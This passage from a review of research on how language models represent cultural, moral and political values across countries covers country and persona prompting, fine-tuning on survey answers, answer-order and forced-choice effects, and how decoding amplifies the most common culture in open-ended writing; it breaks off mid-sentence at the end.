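A model whose default answers resemble those of Finns or Americans may still have learned a good deal about how people in Jordan or Vietnam think. To elicit this knowledge, researchers name a country in the prompt, write the prompt in the country's language, describe an individual respondent in detail, or train the model further on survey answers. These methods often bring a model's average answer closer to a country's, but they rarely reproduce how much the country's people disagree.

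### Naming a country

The simplest method is to tell the model to answer as someone from a particular country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that when Tao and colleagues did this with later GPT models, the match improved for 71–81% of countries. Durmus and colleagues had more mixed results. Mentioning Russia made their model far more disapproving of sex between unmarried adults than Russians are. Wedgwood and colleagues point out that such prompts could also lead the model to justify its answers with stereotypes.

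Wedgwood and colleagues' own study covers newer models and 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and English in Kenya. The table shows how much closer each kind of prompt moved the model's answers to people's answers, compared with the model's default in English. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer in character | Predict an answer |
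|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The models' answers started at a distance of 0.31 to 0.37 from people's answers, and even the best prompt removed only about a fifth of it. The study's 21,008 answers work out to one for each combination of model, prompt, question and language–country pair. A single answer can't match a population that disagrees, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining distance even a perfect model could remove.

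Prompts that asked for a prediction helped most where people's answers differed most from the English default. Three of the four models improved most on Jordan, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. For GPT-5.4, the improvement was only 0.025 for the United States and 0.010 for Great Britain. Qwen's predictions for the United States, Canada and Great Britain were worse than its default. Its answers changed considerably, but only about a quarter improved and about 40% got worse. Naming a country can therefore make predictions worse when the default is already fairly close to that country's answers.

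All four models improved most in the category covering religion and science, where GPT-5.4's distance fell by 0.187. Questions about trust in institutions, corruption and democracy were much harder. GPT-5.4 predicted more trust in institutions in India than the survey found, and missed the unusually high trust that people in China reported. The models seem to have learned the broad contrasts that writers often mention, such as Egypt being more religious than Britain, but they are less reliable on facts that a person would need a survey to discover.

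Models built for a particular region did no better. On the three Arab countries in the study, GPT-5.4's predictions were 0.114 closer to people's answers than its default was. The predictions of Jais, a model built for Arabic, were 0.022 further away than its default. But the version of Jais in the study has only 8 billion parameters, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether more Arabic text would help a large model.

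### Prompting in the country's language

In the earlier two-group example, changing the prompt's language was enough to reverse the majority view. The first column of the table suggests that language alone has little of this effect on real models. Changing the language shifted the four models' answers by an average of 0.105 to 0.137, but it moved three models' answers slightly further from those of the people who speak the language.

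Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, looked at language in more detail. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, 13 survey items about whether actions such as divorce or tax evasion are ever justifiable. The model answered each item ten times in every language the survey's interviewers had used. For countries with several languages, the researchers weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews. In Estonia's score, for example, answers in Estonian counted for 76% and answers in Russian for 24%.

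The model's answers varied between languages, but the variation didn't match the differences between countries. Western countries were closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys, mainly because of personal issues such as abortion, divorce, euthanasia and homosexuality. Populations disagree widely about these, but the model's answers in nearly all languages stayed within the range typical of Western countries. The model condemned bribery, tax evasion and similar acts almost equally in every language.

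The model's answers on political violence varied more than people's. Populations everywhere reject such violence, but in some languages the model rated it as moderately justifiable. A measure of variation alone would count this as an improvement, although it makes the model less accurate.

Language is also a limited stand-in for culture because countries with different cultures can share one. Interviewers used only Spanish in twelve of the countries and territories and only Arabic in seven others. The model's score for an item is therefore the same for every country in each group, however much their people disagree. The effect of language is weak, but prompts about a government may be an exception, since state media can supply much of the text in some languages.

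### Describing an individual respondent

A country's name doesn't show how its people differ from one another, so many researchers add details such as age, sex and education to the prompt. These details are poor predictors of opinion. When da Silva and colleagues included them, the groups that differed in the models' answers were usually not the ones that differ among real people.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, describe people by their values instead. They draw a real respondent from the World Values Survey and turn that person's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into a short written description. The model then answers a new question as that person, giving a probability for each possible answer. They repeat this for many of a country's respondents and average the probabilities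 to predict how the country as a whole would answer.

One study tested 12 models on ten countries, nine from the outer edges of the cultural map and the United Kingdom. When the prompt gave only a country's name, the answers moved towards that country's position but fell short of it. Describing a person's values in the prompt reduced the error in predicting national averages for most combinations of model and country, with the largest gains for countries such as Ghana that models usually match badly. Adding the person's nationality to the description made only a modest further difference.

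This doesn't show that the models knew more about Ghana than their earlier answers suggested, because the descriptions contain what Ghanaians told interviewers. The models only have to predict what else such people are likely to think. Some of the test questions were also close to the descriptions. For example, if a description says that God is very important to someone, it is easy to predict that the person often attends services.

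Even with these descriptions, the models' answers bunched together much more tightly than people's. When Abels and colleagues placed 2,000 simulated respondents per prompt on the cultural map, many landed on exactly the same spots. The usual remedy is to flatten the probabilities, but this also moves the average towards the middle of the scale. Their calibration method corrects for that shift. If $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$ and $r_k$ is the option's number on the scale, the new probability is

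$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} e^{\beta r_k}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 spreads the answers out, and $\beta$ tilts them towards one end of the scale to restore the original average. In the table below, the first column of figures shows the invented poll about business executives, and the second shows an invented model whose answers cluster on "Disagree". Setting $T = 3$ spreads out the model's answers, and $\beta \approx 0.25$ restores their average.

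| Option | People | Model | Flattened only | Flattened and tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree strongly | 10% | 1% | 10% | 7% |
| 2. Agree | 20% | 9% | 22% | 17% |
| 3. Disagree | 40% | 80% | 45% | 46% |
| 4. Disagree strongly | 30% | 10% | 23% | 30% |
| Average | 2.90 | 2.99 | 2.80 | 2.99 |

Calibration brought the spread of the real models' answers much closer to the spread of people's answers. But Abels and colleagues chose $T$ by comparing the models with people on the other questions in the survey, so the extra disagreement comes from the survey data and not from anything the models had learned about the country. The method is still useful for making better forecasts.

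The same problem affects an experiment in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026). Three small open models chose between two options in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. A detailed national profile brought the models closer to the target country than the instruction to be "a person living in" that country did, especially for Vietnam and India. Dang and colleagues conclude that the models already held the relevant information and that richer prompts made it more accessible. But they wrote the profiles from each country's average survey answers, so the prompts may have supplied information the models lacked.

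They also tried to change the models' answers by altering their internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They recorded each model's activity while it processed the same dilemma with a traditional choice and with a secular one, then averaged the difference over many dilemmas. Adding a multiple of that average to the model's activity in later runs pushes its answers in the secular direction. The three models varied a lot in how strongly they responded. Pushing them along one axis of the cultural map also moved them along the other, much as the two kinds of values tend to go together in surveys. This would make it harder to represent a society that is secular but puts economic and physical security first.

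### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If prompts can't bring a model's answers close enough to those of people in a country, a developer can train it further on what those people told interviewers. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this on two open models, Bielik-11B from Poland and Qwen3-4B from China. They tested the models on one question, "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 to 10, and compared the results with those of 63 groups of people in China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by country, sex, age and education.

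Before the extra training, Bielik's worst match on the question about God was with American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Answering as these men, it chose 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of the real men had chosen 10. The researchers picked the five groups that Bielik matched worst, all American, and trained it on those groups' most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. The distance between Bielik's answers and the real answers to the question about God fell for all five groups, by 16.8% on average.

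Czolgowski and Iyasele infer that Bielik had learned patterns in how these Americans respond to surveys in general. But the results for other groups suggest that the training made Bielik's answers more religious whatever the prompt said about the person. Bielik's distance from the Chinese groups rose by an average of 50.2%, while its match with most of the Slovak groups improved. After the training, the five groups it matched worst were all Chinese and aged 50 or over. Slovaks and Americans give God similar importance on average (6.4 and 6.7), but the Chinese average is 2.8.

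This damage was too small to be statistically significant when averaged over all the groups left out of training, because the gains and losses partly cancelled out. A developer who checked only the overall score would have missed it.

With Qwen3-4B, the method failed even for the groups it was supposed to help. The model usually answered 7 or 8 for Chinese people, 52% of whom had answered 1. After training on the answers of five Chinese groups, its answers were on average 13.9% further from theirs, although with only five groups this could be chance. Qwen3-4B is much smaller than Bielik and started further from its targets, and both could have contributed to the failure.

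Training a model on a group's most common answers can't teach it how much the group disagrees, because the examples contain no disagreement. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained models on individual people's answers instead, and the models' answers still lost most of their variety. They trained six small models on 20 respondents from each of 14 countries, then tested the models on 80 other respondents per country with 31 World Values Survey questions. Each prompt gave the respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

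They scored alignment by how close each answer was to that of the real person described, and diversity by how much answers differed between people from different countries. Real people's answers scored 37.9 for diversity, which on a yes-or-no question would mean that two people from different countries disagreed about 38% of the time. The six models' diversity scores fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before training to below 11 afterwards, although alignment improved for all six. Real people used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7.

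Part of this trade-off comes from the alignment score itself. Suppose 60% of a group would answer "yes" to a question. A model that always answers "yes" will agree with a randomly chosen member 60% of the time, but one that answers "yes" 60% of the time, as the group does, will agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Selecting models by how well they match individuals therefore tends to favor models that ignore the minority.

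The score can't explain everything, because some answers collapsed onto an option that was not the most popular. Asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "Trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is a cautious answer, close to most of the others. But more than half of the people chose "Trust somewhat", so that option would have been closer to their answers on average.

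The collapse is also surprising because fine-tuning, like pretraining, rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that fine-tuning may confine cultural information to a small part of the network. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons most active on these questions before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterward.

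Some of the diversity lost in training may have been noise, because random answers would also raise the diversity score. The clearest evidence of harm is that some people's views became harder to reproduce even as the average match improved. For one Nigerian persona, a Qwen model's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 out of 100.

### Estimating other people's moral values

A model that is bad at playing a Nigerian might still be able to say what Nigerians believe. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* by having models estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would respond to a moral questionnaire. The team included Mohammad Atari, who also led the *Which Humans?* study. The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Dolan (2026) describes it in detail in *Scientists tested AI's moral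 compass*.

The human data came from 90,802 people, who rated statements about care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity on a scale of 1 to 5. The sample was weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. Several GPT models, including GPT-4o, estimated each country's average rating for every statement ten times. The researchers also tested models from Meta and Google.

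The models overestimated how strongly people in the United States, Canada and Australia hold moral values overall, and underestimated how strongly people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia do. They also tended to underestimate how strongly people value purity almost everywhere. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. In a comparison with another 4,666 people in nine countries, prompting the models in local languages didn't remove the errors. A different moral questionnaire, covering 63 countries, produced the same pattern.

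In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) seem to contradict this. They had 20 models recall a country's norms on a topic, reason about them and then estimate how acceptable people there find the topic. Across 19 topics and 55 countries, the best model's estimates correlated at 0.90 with the World Values Survey. The average correlation for all the models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world. The regional gap remained, but even the lower figure suggests considerable knowledge of local norms.

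The two studies measure error differently. Zewail and colleagues measured the overall error for a country as a Euclidean distance:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{f=1}^{6} (m_f - h_f)^2}$$

Here $m_f$ is the model's estimate for theme $f$ and $h_f$ is the average rating among people. If the model's estimates are half a point too low on all six themes, the distance is 1.22, even though the estimates correlate perfectly with people's ratings. The correlation therefore does not show when a model makes a whole country look less morally concerned than it is.

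The correlation of 0.90 also combines differences between topics with differences between countries. People nearly everywhere condemn bribery more than divorce, and a model that had learned only this would do quite well without any information about particular countries.

Distance has its own weakness, because habits in using a rating scale can be mistaken for values. If people in one country tend to agree with any statement, their ratings will be high on every theme, and a model that doesn't allow for this will seem to underestimate their morals. The human sample was also recruited online, so it probably contains too many educated people with links to the rest of the world. The GPT models that Dolan names are several generations old, so the size of the errors may well have changed.

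### Missing, hard to elicit or stereotyped

A model that answers badly on behalf of Vietnamese people may have learned the right information but not used it. In that case, a different prompt should help even if it contains no new facts about Vietnamese opinion. For many countries, GPT-5.4's answers came closer to people's when the prompt asked it to predict their answers instead of answering in character, even though the new prompt gave it no more information about them. All 20 models in Mohammadi and colleagues' study also did better when they reasoned and wrote down a number than when the researchers used token probabilities.

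Some apparent gaps in what a model can represent are refusals. When Dang and colleagues asked a Llama model survey questions directly, it refused to answer 10% of them when the prompt gave only a country and 30% when the prompt gave a detailed profile. Post-training can also make a view harder to elicit without removing it from the model.

A view is more likely to be missing from a model if no prompt makes the model more accurate than a guess that uses no knowledge of the group, such as the world average. Researchers can then add facts about the group to the prompt and test the model on questions that those facts do not answer. To check that the facts themselves helped, they could compare the result with the result from an equally long profile with no information about opinions. Neither Dang and colleagues nor Abels and colleagues report this comparison. Even then, a missing view is difficult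 to prove, because someone may later find a prompt that works.

A model's stereotype of a group is easy to mistake for an accurate representation, because the answers change in a plausible direction. To detect a stereotype, researchers can compare the difference the model predicts between two groups with the real difference. Americans and Russians were about equally likely to call sex between unmarried adults unacceptable, so the very high figure that Durmus and colleagues' model gave for Russians implies a difference that the survey doesn't show. Too narrow a spread of answers is another sign of a stereotype. The model gave almost no probability to "Morally acceptable", although many Russians had chosen it.

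People make similar mistakes, including about groups they belong to. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, a study from 2012, American liberals overestimated how much a typical conservative cares about loyalty, authority and purity by about 0.55 standard deviations. Conservatives overestimated it too, by 0.34. A model that learned from what both sides write could pick up the exaggeration along with the facts. One way to check a model for this is to have it answer as different people from the same country, for example a devout Russian pensioner and a Russian student who never goes to church. If its answers barely change, while those of real pensioners and students differ, the model is responding to little besides the word "Russian".

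## What survey answers can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on whose views models express comes from multiple-choice questions. Pollsters assume that someone who picks "Disagree" has read the options and would usually pick it again if the list were reversed. This assumption often failed when researchers tested it on language models, and some well-known results about models' opinions depend on it.

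### Answer order and labels

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks people for facts such as their sex, income and health insurance. They repeated each question with the options in different orders, keeping the labels A, B, C in place. Every model's answers depended substantially on which option was labeled A, and the effect was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

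Averaging a model's answers over the different orders of the options cancels out a bias towards a letter. Suppose the options are "Support" and "Oppose", and a model gives A a probability of 80% whichever option it labels. "Support" then gets 80% in one order and 20% in the other, an average of 50%. If another model gives "Support" 95% when it comes first and 65% when it comes second, the average is 80%. The second model is biased towards both the letter A and "Support".

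After this correction, the base models split their answers almost evenly on every question, including sex, which is close to an even split among Americans, and having given birth in the past year, where most people answer "No". The tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4, which matched the census best overall, was closer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

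A model that answers this way will seem to represent whichever group is most divided. The table shows the score that each of three invented groups would get on OpinionQA's scale when compared with a model that gives every option 25%.

| Group | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.95 |
| Mostly in favor | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.70 |
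| Mostly against | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 0.70 |

The model appears to match the divided group very closely, and its scores for the other two groups are identical even though those groups hold opposite opinions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, models seemed closer to a group the more evenly its answers were spread. The base models in Santurkar and colleagues' study best matched people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. These groups also gave the most evenly spread answers of the income, ideological and religious groups. People over 65 and widowed people gave the least evenly spread answers of the age and marital groups. The ranking could therefore arise even if moderates or Protestants didn't write more of the training text.

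The objection is weaker for newer tuned models. A model has no sex or income to report, so evenly spread answers to census questions do not rule out a default stance on abortion. Three tuned Llama models, among those with the most pretraining, also broke the pattern on opinion questions before the correction for order. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study moved sharply towards Republicans' answers when the asker seemed to be a conservative Republican, so they could not have been ignoring what the options said.

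*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also reports that reversing the order of the answer options moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. To deal with this, the researchers reversed the options in half the runs and converted those answers back to the original scale.

A second safeguard is to compare a model's score with that of a simple baseline, such as equal shares for every option. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer as people with particular demographic details, and used tougher baselines built from real survey answers. One baseline was the most common answer among people with the same details. On World Values Survey questions, all four models predicted individuals' answers 11 to 22 percentage points less accurately than the baseline. Answers in the middle of the scale need a similar check. *An Evaluation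 of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for every country clustered near the middle, and rescored the models to allow for this.

### Forced choices and free answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose between two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, with no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options but did not require the model to choose one, four of the models never did. Even the model that chose most often picked none for about a quarter of the statements.

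The researchers read 100 of the responses that did not pick an option. The model argued both sides in 63 of them and refused to answer in only 6. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed used prompts meant to make the model choose, so those studies may have measured positions that the model takes only when pushed.

Röttger and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each statement. GPT-4 judged whether each text agreed with the statement, and its judgments matched human ones for at least 99% of a sample of 200 texts. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral 7B did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

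It is hard to tell whether questionnaires or essays are more misleading. The one-way pattern could come from a tendency to agree in questionnaires or to disagree in essays, since 79% of the texts in the hand-checked sample expressed disagreement. The writing prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, which many of them would not have done otherwise. Röttger and colleagues prefer written answers mainly because users often ask chatbots for help with writing and rarely give them questionnaires.

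Researchers can use free-text answers on a large scale if a model acts as judge. In *POW* (2025), 27 models wrote essays on the same 62 statements, and an assessor rated each essay's stance. But requiring the judge to sort every essay into "agree" or "disagree" reintroduces the forced choice. Röttger and colleagues avoided this by adding a "neither" category, which included texts that argued both sides.

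A model's apparent preference sometimes disappears when it is allowed a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others, using questions that forced it to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared 11 countries in pairs and also found unequal preferences on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When "No preference" was added as a fifth point, GPT-4o chose it every time. The forced answers may still matter if software built on the model has to choose between people, but they are poor evidence of how GPT-4o will answer a user who asks for its view.

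### Changes that should not matter

Khan and colleagues argue that the cultural values a model appears to hold depend on details of the test. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. In some runs they reversed the options, and in others they asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

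They found similar instability in a hiring task. The models rated cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models were asked for reasons before giving a rating, their average preference between long-term and short-term outlooks shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their preference between letters that accepted hierarchy and letters that did not shifted by only 0.015, so results can be much less stable for some values than for others.

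The 0.114 benchmark probably exaggerates the problem. National averages are close together because averaging hides disagreement among many people, whereas a model gives one answer at a time. Khan and colleagues did not give people the altered questionnaires, so nobody knows how much people's answers would have changed.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested people as well as models. They asked related questions about one topic, such as whether euthanasia is moral and whether it should be legal. They measured how much the answers varied on a scale where 0 means no change and about 0.46 means a complete reversal. People averaged 0.29, and a tuned Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters averaged 0.19. When the researchers reworded a question, large models were also about as consistent as people, or more so. Both people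 and tuned models were less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights.

But this comparison favors the models. A person's answer counts as 100% or 0%, so any change of mind counts as a complete reversal. A model's answer is recorded as a probability, so a fall in support from 55% to 45% counts as a small change, even though it changes the most likely answer. A model that always assigned equal probability to every answer would get a perfect score for consistency without having any stance.

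Smaller and older models seem to give less stable answers. Röttger and colleagues asked models for an opinion using ten slightly different wordings, for example replacing "opinion" with "view". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. Even so, both models scored in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the test's map with all ten wordings.

People's answers are not perfectly stable either. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), 47 Americans answered five everyday dilemmas twice, with the options in a different order the second time, and made the same choice 69.4% of the time. Models can also change their answers for reasons that would not affect a person. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports that typing errors in the questions significantly shifted Llama 2's answers in several tests. *Probable but Not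 Valid* (2026) cites that work as evidence that models react to changes in wording that do not change people's answers.

Comparisons between models may be more reliable than statements about one model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) tested nine open models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt. It is less clear whether this also holds for moral and political questions.

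### Stated values and choices

A model's survey answers could be a poor guide to its advice or actions even if they were perfectly stable. Huang and colleagues gave ten models a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They also had the models choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts, where each option expressed one of the values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was only 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for people. The models' choices were also steadier than their questionnaire scores, varying by 2.5% on average across five wordings of the prompt, while the scores varied by 9.3%.

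The five American and five Chinese models made nearly identical choices, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. The human participants' average choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99, although individuals differed widely. GPT-4o and a Qwen model had written the options, and the options for some values may have been better advice than the others. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that all the models have the same values.

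*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' questionnaire answers on the same ten values with their responses to situations where those values conflict, such as a surveillance plan that would increase security but reduce personal freedom. GPT-4o rated how strongly each response expressed a value, on a scale from 1 to 6. Relative to the other values, tradition rose by an average of 0.78 points in the conflict situations and benevolence by 0.64, and both rose in all ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Conformity fell by an average of 0.99 points, and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature, fell by 0.53.

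The priorities shifted again when the prompt described an emergency and required an immediate choice, with security gaining in all ten models and tradition losing ground in nine. Telling a model to argue for or against a value moved its score in the expected direction for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. But when the prompt invited criticism of universalism or of self-direction (independent thought and action), no model's average verdict was negative.

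Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings matched those of three people about as closely as the people's ratings matched one another. A bigger concern is that the questionnaire and the scenarios may depict a value such as tradition differently, which could shift its score even if the model's priorities stayed the same. The models also wrote about these conflicts without having to act on them.

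The gap between stated values and choices depends heavily on whether a model may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from direct comparisons between values and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" in the direct comparisons, because only its firmer preferences counted. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them because they made so few firm choices.

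*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that the best model it tested, GPT-4o mini, had a match rate of 0.653 between stated values and actions. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) objects that studies of this gap have relied on multiple choice and on prompts that draw attention to the value in question. The "actions" in these studies may therefore have some of the same problems as survey answers.

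Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closer to observing conduct. They offered 20 models pairs of tasks and had them start on the one they chose. Several models strongly favored one position in the pair, so the researchers estimated that bias separately. In a model of this kind, the probability of choosing the first task is

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_1 - \beta_2)}}$$

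where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure how strongly the model prefers each task and $\alpha$ measures its preference for the first position. If $\alpha$ is 1, a model with no preference between the tasks will still pick the first one 73% of the time. With the position effect removed, clear preferences remained, and the models shared many of them. All 20 tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgments. These preferences do not reveal whose morals a model expresses, but they do suggest that surveys make models answer a kind of question they would otherwise avoid.

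### Which findings hold up

Survey answers show the direction of a tuned model's political lean more reliably than its size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way across a range of tests, and the newer models tested by Törnberg and Schimmel fit that pattern. The size depends on the question format and on who seems to be asking. Of GPT-3.5's answers to economic statements that changed between multiple choice and free writing, about two thirds moved to the right.

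Survey answers do not establish that base models best represent moderates, Protestants or people with low incomes, because answers spread evenly across the options would explain the result just as well. To support the claim, researchers would have to correct for answer order and show that the models match these groups better than evenly spread answers do. The education gap that Taday Morocho and colleagues found is better supported, since random guessing would have scored about the same at every level of education. But they tested two small models, and order effects tend to be strongest in small models.

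There is fairly strong evidence that models' default answers are far from those of people in poorer, more religious countries. Researchers have found this gap with different questions, models and measures. GPT-4o also rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time, which a model that spread its answers evenly would not do. Claims about which country is closest are much weaker, because format effects as large as those Khan and colleagues found could easily reorder countries with similar answers.

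Steerability needs a stricter test than default stances do. Naming a group changes a model's answers, but so can reversing the order of the answer options, so steering succeeds only if the answers end up closer to the group's. The answers may also overshoot, exaggerating the differences between groups. In the US General Social Survey data that Chen and colleagues used, people's political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% in the models' simulated answers.

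## Which cultures appear in open-ended writing

Most people ask chatbots to write stories, emails or lists of ideas, not to answer questionnaires. These requests have no answer options, and many don't say where a story is set or whose holidays to list, so the model chooses. A culture that the model can describe well may still rarely appear unless a user names it.

### How decoding amplifies the most common choice

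Amplification occurs when a culture makes up a larger share of a model's output than of its training text or of a stated human population. Some amplification can arise after training, when software turns the model's probabilities into text. Most such software has a temperature setting, $T$. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Santurkar and colleagues used the same calculation to exaggerate each group's answers.

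Suppose a single token determines where a story takes place, and the model's probability for each of three countries matches that country's share of the training text.

| Setting | United States | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 2$ | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| $T = 1$ | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| $T = 0.5$ | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their sum, 0.38. Nigeria's share falls by almost half, although the model hasn't changed. Many programs also drop unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total. If that total were 0.8, the software would keep only the United States and India, and no story would take place in Nigeria.

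*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) reports that minority castes and religions appeared less often in stories by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, than in population statistics. Prompts that encouraged variety sometimes helped, but much of the gap remained. The paper suggests that the model has a "winner-take-all" tendency, which makes its stories more skewed than its training text. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published that text. Temperature is one possible cause of the tendency, and preference training is another, since it can concentrate the model's probabilities on fewer outputs.

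### Questions that leave the place blank

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) reports the broadest test of which countries models choose. The researchers wrote 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, such as which traditional dances exist or what values shape family life. Each question had "in region/place" instead of a country's name, and the prompt told the model to choose the place. The researchers translated the questions into 24 languages and put them to eight models. Another model extracted the places from each answer, and it was right for about 98% of the 264 answers the researchers checked by hand.

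The table gives the share of references to countries where the prompt's language is official, then the number of references to Japan and the United States in all other cases.

| Model | Prompt-language countries | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
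| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |

The models usually picked a country that matched the language of the prompt, which is sensible because someone who writes in Amharic probably wants to read about Ethiopia. Among other countries, Japan was the most common choice in five models and the United States in two, with a tie in Gemini.

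The counting method slightly favors Japan because it excludes English references to the United States, of which the eight models made 2,028, but includes 2,893 English references to Japan. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, each country led in 11. But the method doesn't fully explain Japan's prominence, since the models named Japan more often than the United States even in English. The English references to Japan equal 27% of the number of English questions, whereas Japan has about 1.5% of the world's people.

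The amount of text in a country's language doesn't explain well how often the models name that country. Japanese has a slightly smaller share of Common Crawl than German or Russian, but when writing in languages other than the country's own, the models named Japan 13,261 times, Germany 2,122 times and Russia 755 times. English pages may describe Japanese customs more often than German customs, but the study did not count mentions of countries in any training text.

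The most common choice of country also depended on the subject. The United States came ahead of Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan dropped to third or fourth on politics and history. Greece stood out in answers about beliefs, and South Korea was the third most common choice for media and entertainment.

Models named more countries in languages with more web text. The average model named 157 different places in English and 38 in Amharic. Across the 24 languages, the rank correlation between the number of places named and the language's share of Common Crawl was 0.843, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The amount of text does not fully explain this, because Catalan and Hindi have similar shares (0.17% and 0.19%), yet the models averaged 121 places in Catalan and only 56 in Hindi. In some of the smaller languages, more of the models' answers had no identifiable place, including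 about 31% of answers in Hausa.

### Before and after tuning

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also put the English questions to base models and their tuned versions. They counted the places each model named and measured how evenly it spread its references, using normalized entropy. The usual formula is

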